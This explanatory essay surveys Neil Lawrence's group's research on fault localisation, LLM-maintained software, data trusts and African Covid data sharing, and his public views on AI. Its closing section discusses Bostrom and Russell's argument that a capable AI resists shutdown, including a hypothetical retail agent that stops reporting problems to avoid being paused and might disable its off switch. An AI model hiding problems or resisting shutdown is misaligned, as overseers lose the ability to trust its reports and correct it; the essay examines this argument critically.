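In the first test, Paleyes, Guo and colleagues broke a component of the insurance program so that it labelled every low-value claim as simple. In the run they report in detail, the stream of simple claims got the highest score, 47% of the total, which correctly pointed to the broken component. The stream of complex claims came next with 29%. These percentages are each stream's share of the scores, ignoring minus signs. The researchers present them as probabilities, but 47% is not the chance that the method is right. In a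 second test, they raised the claimed amounts by 50%, and the method correctly identified the incoming data as the cause. Both results held up over 30 repeats.

In *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems* (2023), Paleyes and Lawrence then tried the method on three existing open-source frameworks. They repeated the two insurance tests, slowed down one part of an earthquake-monitoring dashboard, and altered each of two inputs to a DNA analysis. In all five tests, the right component or input had the highest average score over 20 repeats.

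This is a good result for a first demonstration, but the researchers planted every fault themselves, and no graph had more than 20 nodes. Large commercial systems can have hundreds or thousands. The method also can't handle loops, such as the one from the buying system's orders back to its sales data. The graph is complete only for the software, so a public holiday that changes both demand and supply won't appear in it unless somebody records holidays as data. Paleyes and Lawrence say the technique is not ready for production.

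Neither of these 2023 papers credits the fellowship or its grant. Research elsewhere is also still at an early stage. *Causal Software Engineering* (2026), a roadmap, proposes keeping structured records of each change to a system, what else changed at the same time, and which results the engineers expected the change to affect. Such records would cover some of the outside influences that a map of the software leaves out.

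### Software that language models write and maintain

Since 2024 the group has also studied how large language models could be used in such systems. Cabrera, Paleyes and Lawrence (2024), in *Self-sustaining Software Systems (S4)*, propose software that can explain and repair itself using three sources of knowledge. The first is the original requirements and designs, kept up to date in a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). The second is data from the running system, which a data-oriented design would make available. The third is general engineering knowledge, held in a language model adapted to that system.

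Three software agents would connect these sources. One would turn data from the running system into facts in the graph, another would pass information between the graph and the language model, and the third would decide on changes and carry them out. A manager at the retailer could ask in ordinary English why the kettle order fell, and the model could look up the forecast, the stock decision and, if anyone had written it down, the reason for the 10% correction. The streams don't contain that reason, so the proposal adds something to data-oriented architecture. But a language model can also invent a convincing reason, a risk that Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge. Their position paper is intended to start a discussion and reports no working system.

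In *Requirements are All You Need*, Robinson, Cabrera and colleagues (2024) go further and ask whether non-programmers could build and run whole applications just by describing what they want in words, pictures or video. They predicted that this would be possible by 2030. Two of the five authors worked at Cogna, which sells software made this way, so they had a commercial interest in the idea as well as practical knowledge of it.

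They identify three difficulties. Users need help describing what they want precisely enough, they need tests that make sense to them, and the software has to keep working as needs and conditions change. For testing, they suggest a separate conversation in which the user lists what must happen and what must never happen, and the computer turns the answers into automatic checks. A shopkeeper might say that kettles must never run out before a delivery. That check would catch the empty shelf even if the shopkeeper knew nothing about forecasts.

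In 2024, language models still struggled to produce a whole application reliably in one attempt. Coding agents have since improved greatly, which makes the other difficulties more pressing because a model can now build the wrong thing very quickly. *Think Like an Engineer* (2025), from outside the group, still treats ambiguous requests as a major obstacle. It describes a tool that breaks a user's description into separate features, maps which conditions should lead to which actions, and uses the map to check the written requirements.

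The AutoAI Programme page also lists *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models*, which Cabrera and Lawrence wrote with Victor Bastidas and Jennifer Schooling. Systems engineering is the older discipline of designing a complex system as a whole, including the people and organisations around the software. If a retailer ran on self-repairing software, those people would still have to decide many things, including who may change the rule about kettles.

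## Data trusts and Lawrence's public warnings about deployed AI

Software that records everything its components exchange will usually record a lot about customers too. Better records help a retailer's engineers find faults, but they give customers no say in how the company uses the information.

Lawrence wrote about this imbalance before the fellowship. In *The information barons threaten our autonomy and our privacy*, a Guardian article that followed data breaches at Carphone Warehouse and TalkTalk, he warned that people become easier to predict and control as they share more about themselves online. In June 2016 he proposed a remedy, the data trust, in which trustees manage data, or rights over it, for the people it concerns.

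That second article, *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears* (The Guardian, 2016), discusses a deal that gave Google DeepMind the records of as many as 1.6 million people treated at London's Royal Free hospital. The hospital relied on implicit consent and had no obligation to tell the patients. Lawrence asked who was acting on their behalf. His model for a better arrangement was the nineteenth-century British land society, whose members pooled their money to buy a large plot and divided it among themselves. Owning land could bring the right to vote at the time.

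### Bargaining as a group

Lawrence developed the idea with Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham. Their paper *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) argues that the harm from sharing data builds up gradually. One supermarket receipt reveals little, but ten years of receipts may reveal an illness or money trouble. Companies then use such records in many small decisions, few of which are worth fighting in court.

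The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data, gives people the right to request access to their data, its deletion (erasure) or its transfer elsewhere (portability). But using these rights takes time and knowledge, and a company loses almost nothing if one customer has her records deleted. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported that they had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years.

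A data trust would let people use these rights together. Suppose 50,000 shoppers join one whose terms allow medical research but forbid advertising. The trustees could have the members' loyalty card records sent to university diet researchers, who otherwise rely on what people say they eat. If the supermarket passed the records to advertisers, the trustees could demand that it delete all 50,000 members' records. A member who would rather earn money from her data could move to a trust with different terms. The trust could control how the records are used without storing them itself.

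The trustees would owe members a fiduciary duty, which requires undivided loyalty. They could take a salary, but they couldn't profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sued, the trustees would have to show that they had acted properly, and a court could enforce the trust.

An ordinary data-sharing contract offers much less. The company writes the terms, and the customer can accept them or go elsewhere. If two companies agree to share data, the customer isn't a party to the contract. The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed giving companies themselves some fiduciary duties to their users. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company can't be wholly loyal to its users while maximising profits for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who owns shares in the drugs she prescribes.

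The term "data trust" can be confusing because people also use it for agreements between organisations. The AI Sector Deal, which included the Turing AI fellowships, also committed the government to exploring data trusts. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran the resulting pilots in 2019. According to WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, one pilot concerned wildlife data that academics held and app developers wanted. That pilot didn't involve members of the public pooling their rights.

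### Can it work in law, and would anyone join?

A legal report commissioned by the Open Data Institute concluded in 2019 that data is not the kind of property a trust can hold. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trust holds rights, so it doesn't matter whether data is property. For example, a solicitor who keeps a client's money in a bank account holds only a right to payment from the bank, and English law treats that right as held in trust.

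This answers the report well, but a more practical obstacle remains. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that under the GDPR, people could not transfer their rights of access, erasure and portability to somebody else. The regulation let a non-profit body bring complaints and court cases on their behalf, but that is a much narrower power. Trustees would therefore need new legislation before they could do most of what the proposal describes. Delacroix and Lawrence think such a law would be compatible with the GDPR, since companies' obligations would stay the same. They also point out that a contract or a company set up for the same purpose would face the same difficulty.

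The rights also have gaps. A company can refuse to delete data if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping it, and portability doesn't cover the records of credit reference agencies. Trustees could press those agencies to explain what they do with the data, but couldn't take it away from them. A company also has a month to answer an access request, while Delacroix and Lawrence expect trusts to need access within milliseconds.

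Delacroix and Lawrence mostly leave open who would pay. They expect a mixture of public and private money, and ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance and whether the state should fund them as it funds doctors. These questions matter because a strict duty of loyalty does little for a member if the trustees leak her data and can't afford to compensate her.

They also admit that few people may join, and that those who do may already know how to protect themselves. One suggestion is to make large companies tell customers about data trusts. Another is to enrol people in a publicly funded trust by default, as many employers do with pensions, and remind them that they can leave. They recommend great caution with default enrolment, and events in the English health service two years later suggest that this caution was justified.

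### Three pilots

In 2021 NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's data systems in England, announced that it would start collecting patients' records from general practitioners (GPs) automatically. More than a million people opted out within a month, bringing total opt-outs to about three million (Devaney, 2023). The health service paused the plan. A default data trust would have stronger safeguards, but it would also initially include people who had never asked to join.

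Lawrence's group ran the Data Trusts Initiative with Delacroix, and the Cambridge computer science department hosted it. The Initiative backed three pilots, one of them led by Sarah Devaney, a specialist in healthcare law at the University of Manchester. It offered its first research grants in December 2020. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021) listed seven research projects it was funding, one of them on whether the GDPR lets people hand their data rights to a trust, which was still an open question two years after the paper by Delacroix and Lawrence.

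In March 2022 the Initiative announced pilots in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, and at Born in Scotland, a study that follows pregnant women and their children. Devaney's GP Data Trust was the third pilot. Gardner (2022), writing for the Cambridge department, described the launch as a step "from theory to real-world deployment". That description was premature because none of the pilots had yet created a trust.

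The Brixham pilot, led by two architects, aimed to let residents decide together how to use local data on matters such as health and the environment. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* describes a year-long project with workshops, local stories and a data competition. These would be sensible preparations for a trust, but it is unclear whether one followed. At Born in Scotland, researchers looked at how a trust might give participants, including young people, a voice in the use of their data. The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* page lists a blog, an infographic and an animation from July 2023, all explaining the idea, but it is unclear whether the work continued.

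The GP pilot is the best documented. Devaney's team surveyed and interviewed patients who had opted out, and also questioned GPs. They held two focus groups with 24 people in total, who supported medical research but disliked companies profiting from their records, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *Patients happy to share data but want greater control*. Lack of trust was the main reason for opting out. The Rural Services Network's *Research shows patients want more control* reports that participants also wanted continuing control over their data instead of a single yes-or-no choice. These findings support Delacroix and Lawrence's diagnosis, although 24 people are too few to estimate how many of the three million would join a trust.

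The team then built a prototype website where people could set rules for the use of their health data. Two more focus groups broadly liked it. But according to the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* page, the biggest remaining challenge is teaching people enough about health data to take control of it. This is a problem for the original proposal, which was meant to spare people from having to understand the details.

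The legal form also changed. In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2025) report the pilot's findings and argue for running a GP data trust as a charitable incorporated organisation, a type of charity that has its own legal identity, as a company does. Its trustees' main duty is to the charity's purposes, not to each patient. Delacroix and Lawrence had argued against settling for a corporate structure because it would lose some of a true trust's protections. A charity is probably easier to set up and regulate, so the change may well be sensible. Redhead and colleagues present their case as a conceptual argument, though, and the project has published research and a prototype, but no trust that patients can join.

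### Data sharing in Africa during Covid-19

Lawrence's group also studied how organisations shared data when they had little time to design new institutions. For *Increasing data sharing and use for social good* (Amutorine, Lawrence and Montgomery, 2024), Morine Amutorine collected examples of African projects that used data to respond to Covid-19. A questionnaire and an online search between April and October 2021 found 97. Amutorine kept 72 (74 according to the paper's abstract) from 42 countries after checking what data they used, how they got it and how far they had progressed. Twenty-two people who had worked on such projects then attended a workshop, and the researchers chose three cases to examine closely.

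The most informative case is from Ghana, where the national statistics office, Vodafone Ghana and the Flowminder Foundation agreed in 2018 to use mobile phone records for public health and planning. Individual records could never leave Vodafone's servers, even with names replaced by codes. Flowminder analysed them there and took away only combined figures. When the pandemic arrived, the statistics office could therefore quickly show the government how travel restrictions were affecting people's movements.

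In the second case, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data and a United Nations body worked with about 50 countries to find out what data each government needed and who had it. They also helped with the third case, a single website where Nigeria's statistics office published pandemic maps and figures for officials and the public.

Amutorine and colleagues conclude that partnerships formed before the crisis made a large difference. Without them, getting access to data took a long time or proved impossible. Officials often didn't know what data their own institutions held or who could release it, and many were unsure what the law allowed. Some institutions collected data in formats that were hard to analyse. The recommendations include stronger national statistics offices, clearer laws and independent organisations to bring the parties together.

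The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The three detailed cases are all successes, and the researchers did not compare them with similar projects that failed. They also did not measure whether better data improved any country's response to the pandemic.

None of the three cases is a data trust. In Ghana, a committee of senior people from government and universities judged outside requests for data, and the phone users had no vote and no trustee. That arrangement was ready when the country needed it, which strongly supports agreements between organisations. But Amutorine and colleagues also cite research that found widespread mistrust of public bodies holding data in Ghana, so the country also had the problem that data trusts are meant to solve. Research ICT Africa's *African data trusts* warns that trust models developed elsewhere have significant limitations in Africa,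 where laws and social conditions differ.

The fellowship's connection to this work is fairly loose. Its aims included the availability and ethical use of data, and the AutoAI Programme promised policies for trustworthy access to data. But Lawrence proposed data trusts more than three years before the award. The Initiative had its own funding, a donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to ML@CL. The Africa study is on the AutoAI Programme's publication list, but according to the paper it received no specific grant from any funder. The fellowship may have paid for some of Lawrence's time on this work, but the pilots should not be counted among its products.

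### The Great AI Fallacy

Lawrence's public talks also warn about the effects of expecting too much of AI. By April 2020 he was speaking about what he calls the Great AI Fallacy. In *The Great AI Fallacy*, he describes it as the implied promise that AI will be the first form of automation to adapt to people. Earlier machines made people adapt to them, as when factory workers had to keep pace with the production line. He saw no evidence for the promise and thought it was making businesses less sceptical than they should be.

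A manager who believes the promise may buy a model and leave no money for training staff, changing procedures or checking the data. Lawrence estimates, from anecdotal experience, that a machine learning project should spend about 80% of its resources on data and 20% on the model. He compares new data to a USB stick found on the ground that might contain one very useful piece of code. A sensible engineer would test everything on the stick, record what she found and keep monitoring the code once it is in use, and data needs even more care because it keeps changing.

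Lawrence offers no survey of managers to show how common the fallacy is. The deployment cases in the group's own review give his argument some indirect support, since projects such as Sepsis Watch needed a lot of work to fit into people's jobs. The belief has moved closer to the truth since 2020, because language models now accept instructions in ordinary English and adjust to the person using them. But companies still have to reorganise work around these models and check what they produce.

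Lawrence also compares how quickly people and computers can communicate their own calculations. He puts an average English word at 12 bits of information, so a speaker at 160 words a minute conveys about 2,000 bits a minute, compared with billions for a computer. He estimates that simulating a brain would take 16 billion billion calculations a second. At one bit per calculation, a person would need 8 million billion minutes, or about 15 billion years, to describe one second of thought, while a computer needs only minutes to transmit a second of its own work.

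The brain estimate comes from the Met Office's supercomputer, and it is probably a thousand times too high. No machine on the standard public ranking reached even one billion billion calculations a second until 2022. The corrected answer would be about 15 million years, so the contrast still holds. A more serious weakness is that people can explain a decision without reporting every calculation in their brains.

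Lawrence concludes that human and machine intelligence are very different, and that people misjudge machines by assuming they have human motives. In his March 2021 talk *Auto AI*, he said that people who fear AI "worry about the wrong things", because they imagine more powerful versions of themselves. He thought the real danger was that computers would make decisions without supervision, because they can't communicate deeply with people.

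Some of his statements about what computers can do are now out of date. In the same period he said that computers were poor at predicting moods, had no complex internal model of who we are, and couldn't understand the depth of the six-word story "For sale, baby shoes, never worn". Current language models readily explain that the baby probably died and can discuss why the story is sad. Whether this counts as understanding is debatable, but it makes communication a much weaker explanation for unsupervised decisions. A system that predicts people's feelings well may also be better at persuading them to stop checking it.

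### Two ways to lose control

By May 2023, when Lawrence gave the Strachey Lecture at Oxford, he was putting more emphasis on control. According to ML@CL's summary, people who hand decisions to machines they don't understand lose control over their destiny. In his 2024 book, *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence asks what would be left of human intelligence after removing everything machines can do. The title refers to the original meaning of "atom", something that cannot be cut.

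While discussing the book, Lawrence told Koetsier, in *AGI*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is "kind of nonsense". He thinks the idea misunderstands intelligence. *The artificial key to a better tomorrow* (Çıtak, 2024) shows that he was publicly rejecting the goal by September 2024. Since then, single models have become able to write software, do advanced mathematics and carry out long office tasks. This makes "general" a more useful description than it was in 2024, though it doesn't prove that intelligence can be measured on one scale.

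His policy advice follows from the idea that AI should support people instead of replacing them. *How Do We Cope with Rapid Change Like AI/ML?* (Lawrence, 2024), slides for a November talk, quotes a member of the public in Liverpool who wanted AI to be "like a co-pilot to someone". The remark came from public discussions on AI in public services that ai@cam had helped organise. In a Financial Times article that ai@cam summarised in December 2024, Lawrence argued that innovation should more closely follow what the public wants. His example was technology that gives nurses more time with patients.

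Researchers who expect a more drastic loss of control have a different argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* in 2014 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in *Human Compatible* in 2019. They start with a system that is very good at planning and whose goal differs slightly from what its owners want. Whatever the goal, the system is less likely to reach it if someone switches it off, and more likely to reach it with extra money or computing power. It therefore has a reason to resist correction. If it is also better than people at hacking or persuasion, it may succeed.

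Suppose the retailer gives a capable AI agent the goal of increasing sales. The agent learns that managers pause it whenever it reports a problem, so it stops reporting problems. It doesn't need ambition, fear or other human motives to do this, so Lawrence's 2021 criticism of people who imagine machines as stronger humans doesn't rebut this argument.

Lawrence's rejection of AGI is a more relevant reply, but it only partly answers Bostrom and Russell's argument. A system that was very good at planning, hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it were worse than a child at something else. A better objection would be that real systems may not pursue one goal so consistently, or that people will notice the trouble early enough to fix it. The argument assumes the opposite on both points, and neither assumption is certain.

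Lawrence's own concern requires fewer assumptions, because a company can lose control of its decisions through intellectual debt even when no system is resisting anyone. Good records and a reliable off switch would help with both dangers, but they would help much less if the agent could alter the records or disable the switch.
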